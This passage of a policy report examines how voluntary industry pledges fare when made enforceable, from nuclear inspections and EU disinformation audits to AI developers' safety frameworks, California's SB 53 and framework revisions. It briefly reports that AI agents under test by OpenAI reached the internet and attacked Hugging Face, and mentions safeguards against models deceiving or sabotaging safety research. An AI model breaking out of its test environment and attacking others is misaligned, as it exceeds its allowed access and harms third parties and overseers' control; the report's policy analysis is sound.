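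In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed several safeguards for audits of AI developers. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties, and standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor. Anyone moving between an auditor and a developer would have to wait a set period first. A separate body would oversee auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, much as an American board oversees the accountants who audit listed companies. Brundage and colleagues also called for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors, so they evidently did not expect these safeguards to be enough.

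The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) depends on the industry's money too, since each company contributes according to the number of reactors it owns. But a company cannot switch to a more lenient inspector and keep its standing with the insurer. The other companies that fund INPO also want strict inspections, because a serious accident at one plant would hurt them all. An inspector on loan from another plant might still be lenient with staff who could later inspect the inspector's own plant.

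Companies have less reason to pay for a strict inspector when one company's failure would do little harm to the others. Independent funding for inspectors therefore matters more when companies promise to cut gradual pollution than when they promise to prevent a reactor accident.

No study has tested these ingredients one at a time, so the last column of the table is a judgement about how well the cases isolate each one.

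| Ingredient | Cases that support it | Limits | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside verification | INPO's inspections | Food companies passed checks on narrow promises; the effect of Responsible Care's later audits is unclear | Moderate when inspectors can judge substance, weak when they check only the wording |
| Comparison between companies | INPO's private grades | Published results did not keep platforms fast under the hate speech code | Weak, because INPO used it alongside everything else |
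| Sanctions | Denmark's repayable rebates; INPO members' insurance | Danish savings were only 2–8% | Moderate for persuading firms to join, weak for how much they then do |
| Background threat | The RSPB's comparison of schemes; Peach Bottom; offshore deaths | Other policies or local conditions may explain part of the difference | Moderate, and drawn from the widest range of cases |
| Private benefit | Port Lincoln's fishery; aviation; nuclear insurance premiums | Private and public interests rarely match so closely | Moderate, but mostly from individual cases without a comparison group |

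## What happens when a voluntary promise becomes legally enforceable?

American nuclear operators listened to their own inspectors partly because a government regulator could shut their plants. A government can also give a company's promise legal force. It can punish the company for misleading the public, use an industry's code to judge whether companies are obeying a law, or require each company to follow its published policy. These methods make breaking a promise riskier, but they also give companies a reason to promise less.

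### Punishing a broken promise as deception

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a law against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. If a company makes a promise that matters to consumers and then breaks it, the FTC can treat the promise as deceptive, even if the company had no duty to make it.

The FTC normally cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It usually negotiates an order forbidding the company to mislead people again, and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of telling users they could keep information private and then repeatedly allowing others to see it. Facebook settled without a fine, and the order became final in 2012. In 2019 the FTC alleged that Facebook had broken the order by misleading users about how much control they had over their data. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its revenue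 for the previous year.

Twitter had told users that it protected their information from unauthorised access, but in 2009 hackers twice took administrative control of the service. An FTC order against the company became final in 2011. Between 2013 and 2019 Twitter asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to keep their accounts secure, but also used them to target advertisements. In 2022 it agreed to pay $150 million.

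A company under such an order can no longer withdraw its promise. Both orders were to last 20 years and required regular outside assessments of how each company protected data. But the orders did not stop either company from misleading users again, and the penalties came seven and eleven years after the orders.

Vague promises are much harder to punish than specific ones, because the FTC has to show that a claim was misleading. If a company promises never to give phone numbers to advertisers, one record of a transfer proves the promise false. But a company that says only that it "takes privacy seriously" can point to its privacy staff and training even if it shares the numbers. American courts often dismiss such boasts as "puffery", meaning sales talk that no reasonable customer relies on.

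Deception law also requires that a claim matter to consumers' decisions. A promise to governments about preventing catastrophes may not affect which product anyone buys, so the law fits it less well than it fits a promise about privacy. A company's lawyers can reduce the legal risk further by removing the words that would let an outsider prove a promise false.

### Using the disinformation code to judge legal compliance

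The EU's Digital Services Act applies even to companies that have made no voluntary commitments. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess "systemic risks", including those from disinformation, and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. However, the Act does not specify which measures against disinformation are enough.

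The disinformation code became part of the DSA's framework on 1 July 2025, according to the European Commission's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026). This is co-regulation, in which industry writes the commitments and a public authority audits or enforces them. Because the commitments kept their 2022 wording, the change could eventually show what enforcement adds.

Each year an independent auditor must check whether a large platform has kept the commitments it accepted. Democracy Reporting International explains that a platform that receives a negative finding has a month to address the auditor's recommendations and must tell the Commission how it has carried them out.

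The code also serves as a "benchmark of compliance", which means the Commission can compare a platform's measures with it. For example, a platform that accepts and keeps the commitments on fact-checking can cite them as evidence that it is dealing with disinformation. A platform that prefers to let users add notes to misleading posts can reject those commitments, but would have to show that its notes work at least as well. Breaking a commitment is not automatically illegal, because the Commission would still have to show that the platform had failed in its duties under the DSA.

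The platforms keep considerable influence over the audits. They choose and pay the auditors, and tell them which benchmarks they use to monitor their own compliance. The preamble to the Code of Conduct on Disinformation (*The Code*) expects these benchmarks to differ between companies because their services differ. Jahangir's *The EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025) quotes Stephan Mündges, who helped score the platforms' first reports under the 2022 code, as saying that the DSA left platforms "wiggle room" to set their own benchmarks. If a platform defined "timely" help for fact-checkers as a reply within 30 days, an auditor might find that it had complied even if fact-checkers waited that long.

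Earlier audits under the DSA show how companies can respond to criticism. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) describes how X, formerly Twitter, received a relatively critical first audit from FTI Consulting and then hired a different firm, BDO. In 2026, FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. The site had again refused to introduce age verification for all visitors, arguing that this would push people towards less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy.

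In March 2026, the platforms published their first reports since the conversion, covering July to December 2025. The Commission announced the reports without judging whether the platforms had done enough (Digital Watch, *Digital Services Act disinformation signatories publish first 2026 reports*, 2026). The 2026 audits were still appearing at the end of the year, and as of 1 December companies had not yet published all of their documents (Scott and Jahangir, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, 2026). It is too early to say whether the audits have made platforms follow the code more faithfully.

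### Holding AI developers to their own frameworks

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the most advanced AI models. The largest developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they will test for and respond to severe risks from their models. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* lists some of the required subjects, including how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, protects unreleased models from theft and governs its own use of them. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage.

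The company must then follow its framework and must not make misleading statements about doing so. It can change the framework but must publish any significant change, with reasons, within 30 days. Employees must have a way to report perceived catastrophic risks anonymously, according to the law firm O'Melveny. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

SB 53 closes two gaps in deception law. A large developer cannot avoid liability by publishing nothing, and if it breaks its framework, the attorney general does not have to show that it misled consumers. But the developer still decides what level of risk it will accept and which safeguards it will use.

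The first public accusation that a developer had broken SB 53 by ignoring its own framework came within weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and classed its cybersecurity risk as "high". The Midas Project, a campaign group, said that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards to stop such a model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research, and that the company appeared not to have put them in place.

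OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and it believed this model could not. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the company called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in a safety report released with the model. OpenAI also admitted that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on indirect tests. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous.

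Under a voluntary framework, OpenAI's interpretation would have settled the matter. Under SB 53, a court could reject it, but only if the attorney general sued, and the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. The office has been preparing to enforce the state's AI laws. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, by Hirst and Hossain, describes the office's plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

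#### California's suit against OpenAI

The attorney general did sue OpenAI in November 2026, over a different matter. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attorney general opened an investigation into the attack. He continued to monitor whether the wider industry was obeying California's laws, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

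The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. It also accuses the company of not following "its own internal policies".

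The case therefore looks more like an FTC deception case than a direct test of the duty to follow a published framework. SB 53 could still matter, because California's unfair competition law covers unlawful as well as misleading practices, so prosecutors can use it to pursue breaches of other laws.

Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. At that rate, 400 violations would equal the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53, but the total could grow quickly if a court counted each misled customer as a separate violation. The state also wants a court to order OpenAI to change its conduct and give up any profits from unlawful practices.

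OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The company told Boone (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026) that it had published detailed reports on the attack and strengthened its safeguards. Florida had already sued OpenAI in June under the state's law against deceptive practices (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). That suit concerns the safety of ChatGPT's users and seeks up to $10,000 per violation.

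#### The European code for general-purpose AI

The EU's AI Act sets legal duties for companies that provide general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task. Providers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice, drafted by independent experts, that describes one way to meet these duties. Its safety chapter commits signatories to write a safety framework, carry it out and send it to the EU's AI Office.

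Companies may refuse to sign, but must then show another way that they meet the AI Act's requirements. Meta refused, while Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act delayed the Commission's power to impose them until August 2026, so there is little enforcement to judge yet.

A developer that signs the European code has less freedom than one under SB 53, because outsiders wrote the requirements its framework must meet. It still decides many things itself, including how much risk is acceptable, but it has to justify those decisions to a regulator.

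### The cuts before the disinformation audits

Companies that expect enforcement can also lower their commitments before it begins. The platforms may have done this when they cut the number of measures they accepted under the disinformation code by 31%. Democracy Reporting International took that figure from the documents in which each company lists the measures it accepts for each service.

The organisation counted the code's 128 measures plus four commitments that had no separate measures, for a total of 132. It then compared the 2022 and 2025 lists for 11 services. Its figures, added up by company, show that the cuts were uneven.

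| Company | Services | Measures accepted in 2022 | Measures accepted in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 3 | 223 | 101 | −55% |
| TikTok | 1 | 114 | 72 | −37% |
| Google | 3 | 216 | 155 | −28% |
| Meta | 4 | 292 | 253 | −13% |
| All four | 11 | 845 | 581 | −31% |

The totals count a measure once for every service that accepted it. Microsoft made almost half of all the cuts, and without Microsoft the fall would have been 23%. X is not in the figures because it had already left the code.

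The count gives every measure equal weight, so attending meetings of the code's task force matters as much as working with fact-checkers. The platforms cut the measures on the task force by only 5%, but those on fact-checking by 64%, political advertising by 55% and support for researchers by 52%. The 31% average therefore understates the retreat on some of the code's main subjects. It also covers only what platforms promise, and a platform can continue work it no longer promises to do.

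#### The platforms' reasons

Google, Microsoft and TikTok said the measures on political advertising were irrelevant because the companies banned such advertisements. Democracy Reporting International objected that platforms still have to identify political advertisements to enforce a ban. It had found political actors getting around TikTok's ban during elections in Romania. TikTok said it would try to keep publishing figures on enforcement.

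Google called the fact-checking measures neither "relevant, pertinent, nor practicable" for its search engine and YouTube, and said it offered users other tools. Microsoft's LinkedIn said the measures were out of proportion to its risks. But in its own risk assessment, LinkedIn had rated the risk from election misinformation as "high" and listed work with outside fact-checkers among its responses.

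All the companies dropped a commitment to fund and work with an independent body that would vet researchers seeking access to data. LinkedIn complained that other commitments were hard to audit, which was the clearest sign that the coming audits had influenced a decision.

#### Whether the audits caused the cuts

The timing fits the idea that companies accept promises more freely when nobody can enforce them. However, the platforms knew when they signed the 2022 code that it was intended to become part of the DSA, so the prospect of audits was not new in 2025, although it was much closer.

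The code's procedures also affected the timing, because signatories that wanted to change their commitments before the conversion had to submit revised lists with their conversion requests. January 2025 was therefore a natural time to record changes that companies wanted for any reason, including some that had built up since 2022.

American politics also changed that month. Mark Zuckerberg announced on 7 January that Meta would end its US fact-checking programme, and observers expected the new US administration to oppose European regulation of American platforms. Yet Meta kept most of its European fact-checking commitments, warning that it might review them, while Google and Microsoft dropped theirs.

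Comparing services within one company removes some of these influences. Democracy Reporting International considered Meta's messaging apps, WhatsApp and Messenger, to be outside the DSA's scope in principle. Meta cut the measures it had accepted for these apps by 9%, compared with 14% for Facebook and 15% for Instagram. This difference is consistent with audits encouraging cuts, but it is small, and Meta had initially accepted only about 30 measures for each messaging app.

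X's departure is even harder to attribute to the audits, because X left more than two years before the code became auditable and some months after changing owners. The audits probably contributed to the later cuts, but the figures cannot show how much of the 31% the audits caused.

### Enforceability against ambition

Making promises enforceable helps the public only if better compliance makes up for the promises that companies withdraw. Suppose a platform makes 100 equally useful promises and keeps 50. If it drops 31 because of an audit, it has to keep 50 of the remaining 69, or 72%, to do as much good as before. If it had been keeping more than 69 of the original promises, even keeping all 69 that remain would leave the public worse off.

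The result also depends on which promises a company drops. The platforms had reported worst on support for researchers under the 2022 code, and they later cut more than half of those measures. If they had not been keeping these promises, their conduct may have changed very little. Even so, outsiders lost a standard for criticising them.

The trade-off is sharpest when a company can choose its own promises and faces a penalty only for breaking them. Deception law works this way, since a company that says nothing is usually safe. SB 53 requires large developers to promise something but sets no minimum level of safety. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law basically asks a company to adopt a voluntary plan of its choice, be honest about it and change it as needed. A developer that writes a demanding framework therefore takes on more legal risk than a competitor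 that writes a lenient one.

Companies gain less from dropping a promise when a legal duty remains. X was outside the disinformation code when it received the first major fine under the DSA, of €120 million. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* lists the fine among the main events of 2025. The Commission's reasons included researchers' poor access to data and an inadequate advertising library, both of which the code also covers.

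## Are AI developers' safety pledges going the same way?

California and the EU have given legal weight to safety frameworks that AI developers first wrote as voluntary pledges. The developers had been making looser promises since 2023, when several made theirs at the White House. Researchers have examined how far companies kept those early promises, what the frameworks commit them to, and how developers have rewritten the frameworks.

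### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to have their own staff and outside experts test their models for dangerous behaviour (red-teaming) and to report publicly on what their models could do. They also promised to protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model.

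Some of the wording was very loose. For example, the companies would "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams" and to "protecting children". The July text was also narrow in scope. It covered only models more powerful than any yet released, so a company had promised nothing about a new model that only matched OpenAI's GPT-4. In September the White House changed this to cover any model more powerful than the company's own best one.

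Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for all 16 companies. They accepted only evidence that the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored all the answers separately and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. A zero on a question means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company may have done the work without disclosing it. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to report publicly.

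This limitation matters most for the security of model weights, because a company that describes its defences in detail may help thieves. Eleven companies scored zero on that commitment, and the average score was 17%. The paper also gives an average of 23%, which comes from giving the software company Palantir full marks, although the text lists Palantir among the eleven. Either way, the public has little evidence that most signatories kept this promise.

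Some of the high scores are just as hard to interpret. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated audio and images, but many earned those points because they made no audio or image models. The eight that made such models averaged 84%. All 16 companies got credit for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a consortium set up by the US government. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let a federal institute test their models directly. A company could therefore keep the promise to join a forum without telling the government anything non-public.

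Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company did something else that worked against it. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children because it partners with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The scores also do not show what the commitments changed. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which it had good commercial reason to advertise anyway. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices were already closer to the commitments, which would partly explain their higher scores.

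### What the safety frameworks promise

In May 2024, 16 companies signed a further set of commitments at an international AI summit in Seoul, and others joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework. A typical framework sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and describes what the developer will do if a model reaches them.

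*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the twelve frameworks that companies had published by then. Six other companies, including France's Mistral and China's Zhipu, had promised a framework but not published one. The assessment used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gave more credit for a firm commitment than for a statement that the company "may consider" doing something.

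Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI's at 33%. Cohere's scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. The criteria are based on practices that older industries took decades to develop, so these scores are less bad than they look. But a framework that combined the best existing provision on each criterion would have scored 54%, so developers had left out many commitments that at least one competitor had found practical.

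Most frameworks gave the developer discretion over its most important decisions. Companies used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for steps like pausing development, and often did not make clear who would have the final say. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. They tended to use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without explaining how to measure them.

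The frameworks were stronger on procedure. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for describing how they would decide whether to develop or release a model. But these are input commitments, so they do not stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

Few companies gave outsiders much power to check their decisions. Anthropic promised a third-party review about once a year, but only of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Responsible Care's reviewers had a similarly narrow task. OpenAI's internal safety group advised its leaders, who could also decide without it. No company promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

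Stelling and colleagues scored what companies wrote, not what they did, so a careful developer with a short framework could score badly, and a developer could score well on promises it later broke. For instance, xAI promised to share its test results but released Grok 4 in July 2025 without the usual document describing them. SaferAI, the organisation behind the assessment, had helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third. The researchers published their reasons for every score, so readers can check whether this affected the result.

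Developers sometimes dropped exact thresholds. xAI's draft framework set specific limits on capabilities, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. xAI removed them from the final framework it published that August.

### How developers have revised their frameworks

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every available version of the twelve companies' frameworks and traced 710 commitments from one version to the next. The study set aside mere rewording and counted a change as material if it altered what a commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how firmly the company was bound, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a test result.

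Zhu then compared each material change with the developer's own account of the revision, such as a list of changes or a blog post. Under the strict test, a developer has identified a change only if a reader could learn from its account that the commitment, or the specific group it belongs to, had changed and in which direction. Under the lenient test, the account only has to refer to the commitment or its group.

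One change by Microsoft passes the lenient test but fails the strict one. The company had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, then changed this to at least every twelve. Its account of the change mentioned "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". A reader would learn that the frequency had changed, but not that Microsoft had halved it.

Developers failed to identify 64% of 392 material changes under the strict test and 30% under the lenient one. The table shows one revision by each of the seven developers that have published more than one numbered or dated version.

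| Developer and versions | Weakened, removed or moved to another document | Strengthened | New | Not identified (strict test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| Microsoft, first to 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
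| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 | No account published |

Across all the revisions in the study, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments (230 of 306) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The 230 include 54 changes that strengthened a commitment in one way and weakened it in another. Excluding those 54 changes, the share is 70%.

The 75% also leaves out 173 new commitments. If each of those counted as a strengthening, weakenings would make up just under half of all material changes. Developers were adding new promises while loosening existing ones. The study did not measure how much the new promises are worth, so it does not show whether the frameworks became weaker overall.

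Under the strict test, developers failed to identify 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. Under the lenient test, the figures were nearly equal, at 33% and 30%. So developers usually mentioned the subject of a weakened commitment, but were less likely to say that they had weakened it. For example, Google DeepMind had set a threshold at AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". It removed the number and replaced the dates with "historical rates", and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

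Removing a number does not always weaken a promise in practice, because the number may have been too easy to meet. xAI once required a system to have a dishonesty rate below 50% on a test called MASK before release, so a model that was dishonest in 49% of cases would have passed. In June 2026 xAI replaced this limit with a general statement that it judges whether each risk is acceptable.

#### How reliable the counts are

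The percentages depend heavily on AI. Claude, a model made by Anthropic, helped with the first round of coding, and Zhu then checked 244 of the 710 commitments individually and a small sample of the rest. Three more runs of the same model did not match some of the results, which led to a second check of 249 commitments. No other person coded the changes independently.

Two other Claude models then coded a sample of 50. Their coding closely matched Zhu's on which changes were material and whether they weakened a commitment. Agreement on whether the developer had identified a change was about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect, below the 0.667 that researchers usually require even for tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreements concerned partly identified changes like Microsoft's. The models' strict rates were 52% and 55%, compared with Zhu's 58%, so the total is probably off by only a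 few points. But all the models belong to one family and may make the same mistakes.

The 64% also excludes xAI, which published no account of any revision, and five of Anthropic's seven revisions, for which Anthropic published marked-up copies showing every edit. Zhu left those five out because nothing in them was hidden. Anthropic did not publish a marked-up copy of its largest revision, in 2026.

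Iowa Public Radio reported in *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) that a third-party review had found leading AI companies quietly backing away from some safety protocols.

SB 53 and the EU code require developers to explain revisions to their frameworks, but a general explanation can leave out individual changes. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and state whether it strengthens or weakens the framework. A developer could still weaken its framework, but outsiders would be able to see that it had done so.

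### When a rival does not hold back

Anthropic's framework has changed most on when the company would stop. In the first version, Anthropic committed to pause training or delay releases whenever its models became too capable for its existing safety measures. In version 2.0, it promised instead to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if it could not immediately put the required safeguards in place. Anthropic did not mention this change in its account of the revision.

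Version 2.2 still contained a firm promise to pause training if a new model needed stronger security than Anthropic had. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced it with a promise to delay development if it had, or was about to have, a highly capable model and had clear evidence that no competitor would soon develop one. Anthropic could end the delay once it no longer believed it had a significant lead. It also dropped a commitment to delete model weights in some circumstances.

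Anthropic explained this change openly, saying it wanted "more realistic unilateral commitments that are difficult but still achievable in the current environment" and that the whole industry needed to address some risks together. It also said it was restructuring the framework before its models reached the higher levels of risk. The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for all developers.

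There is a reasonable case for this. If one developer pauses while its rivals continue, it loses customers and influence, and the dangerous capability may arrive anyway. A company that expects to break its promise in that situation does better to say so beforehand. But the original promise was valuable because it did not depend on what competitors did, and Anthropic dropped it as the time when it might apply drew closer. Anthropic also decides for itself whether it is in the lead.

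Anthropic's explanation was also incomplete. It ran to about 14,000 words, but under the strict test it did not identify 58 of the 86 material changes. One of the 58 was the removal of a promise to keep a list of further capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

Version 2 of OpenAI's framework has a similar condition, which lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI included this clause in its list of changes. The clause makes some sense if the rival's system is already available, because people who want to misuse AI can use that one. But the rival's system may be harder to use, or dangerous in a different way, so a second unprotected system could add to the harm.

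Google DeepMind now also lets itself consider how much risk a model adds beyond that of models competitors have already released. Stelling and colleagues warn that such comparisons could let the whole industry lower its standards gradually. Suppose, with invented figures, that every developer may release a model up to 10% riskier than the riskiest one on the market. After five such releases, the riskiest model could be 61% riskier than at the start, although every developer has passed its own test.

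A stronger test of a pledge is whether a company keeps it when that means losing money or falling behind. None of the three studies can show how often companies do this, because all three relied on what companies had published. Internal records can sometimes reveal more. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a New York Times investigation based on OpenAI emails. The newspaper reported that OpenAI ignored staff's security concerns months before its agents attacked Hugging Face, and that executives called for faster testing, which went ahead without proper security checks.

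### The 2026 Joint Commitment

That attack increased the pressure on developers to accept more oversight. On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with President Trump. It describes four layers of controls and audits. Companies would monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour, give oversight staff enough power to act, bring in outside evaluators, and have an independent board committee review progress.

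These measures would fill gaps. Stelling and colleagues had found that seven of the twelve frameworks did not provide for internal audits, and that few gave the board a clear role in overseeing risk. But the signatories only "believe" that each company "should" adopt them. Read literally, the document commits the six companies only to "meet regularly to establish standards and best practices", which the Council on Foreign Relations noted is the one promise that uses "will".

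Connor Martin, who made that criticism, used to negotiate agreements with companies for the US government committee that reviews foreign investment. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable and enforceable. Trump called the Joint Commitment "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objected that the commitment left the companies free to decide the scope and scale of their own oversight.

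The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, was more favourable. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called the commitment "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but acknowledged that it left other questions unanswered. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also presented it as a beginning, saying it was not "the only thing we will ever do". The European disinformation code became more exact only after the European Commission pressed for changes.

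It is unclear whether the US government will apply similar pressure. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering whether to make the commitment binding. But according to Duball, Trump still opposed federal legislation and Congress was deadlocked, so the threat of a federal law is weak.

The commitment is too recent for a study like the one on the 2023 promises. In December 2026, companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia signed another pledge, the Dumfries House Principles. These ten principles for responsible AI followed a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit, drafted them after two months of negotiations.

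### How AI differs from the older industries

Much of this resembles what happened in chemicals, banking and social media. AI developers have promised procedures more often than results, decided for themselves what their discretion clauses allow, and loosened promises that might soon have become expensive. Their incentives are also similar. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a leaked filing showing that Anthropic lost $8 billion in 2025 on revenue of $4.6 billion. Spending more on safety makes commercial sense for such a company only if it earns as much as spending on better models.

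Researchers have measured AI developers' promises much better than their conduct, because outsiders can see very little of the results. Researchers studying Responsible Care, by contrast, could at least look up each plant's reported emissions. AI developers publish successive versions of their frameworks, which made Zhu's study possible, but there is no comparable register of how dangerous their models are or how well their safeguards work.

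The AI signatories also seem to differ from Responsible Care's members, which tended to be the dirtier chemical firms. The first AI companies to sign the White House commitments later scored better than those that followed. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, averaged 74%, and the other ten signatories averaged 41%. This is some evidence against adverse selection, although large companies may simply publish more about what they do.

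AI developers also have a better excuse for vague wording and frequent revisions. A chemical company in 1990 knew which substances it was releasing, but an AI developer has to write rules for capabilities that do not exist yet, and a threshold that seems sensible one year may turn out to measure the wrong thing the next. This uncertainty justifies changing a threshold, but not hiding the change. It also makes mistakes more dangerous. Stelling and colleagues point out that older industries improved their safety practices by learning from accidents, which may be impossible if the first serious AI accident is irreversible.

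Competition also makes the problem harder. A disaster caused by one AI developer would probably damage the others, as in nuclear power. But American nuclear operators were not racing to build a more powerful product. Each AI developer can gain a great deal by moving faster than its rivals, so it has a stronger reason than the nuclear operators did to relax its own rules when a rival does.

Developers could reduce this pressure by agreeing on common rules, but competition law may not allow it. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked the government to waive such restrictions so that developers can work together on safety.

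*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed creating a body that would test advanced models before release. The talks followed a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for an organisation like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. That authority is a private body that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision and can fine them or expel them from the business. An AI body that could test models but not delay their release would have much less power over its members.
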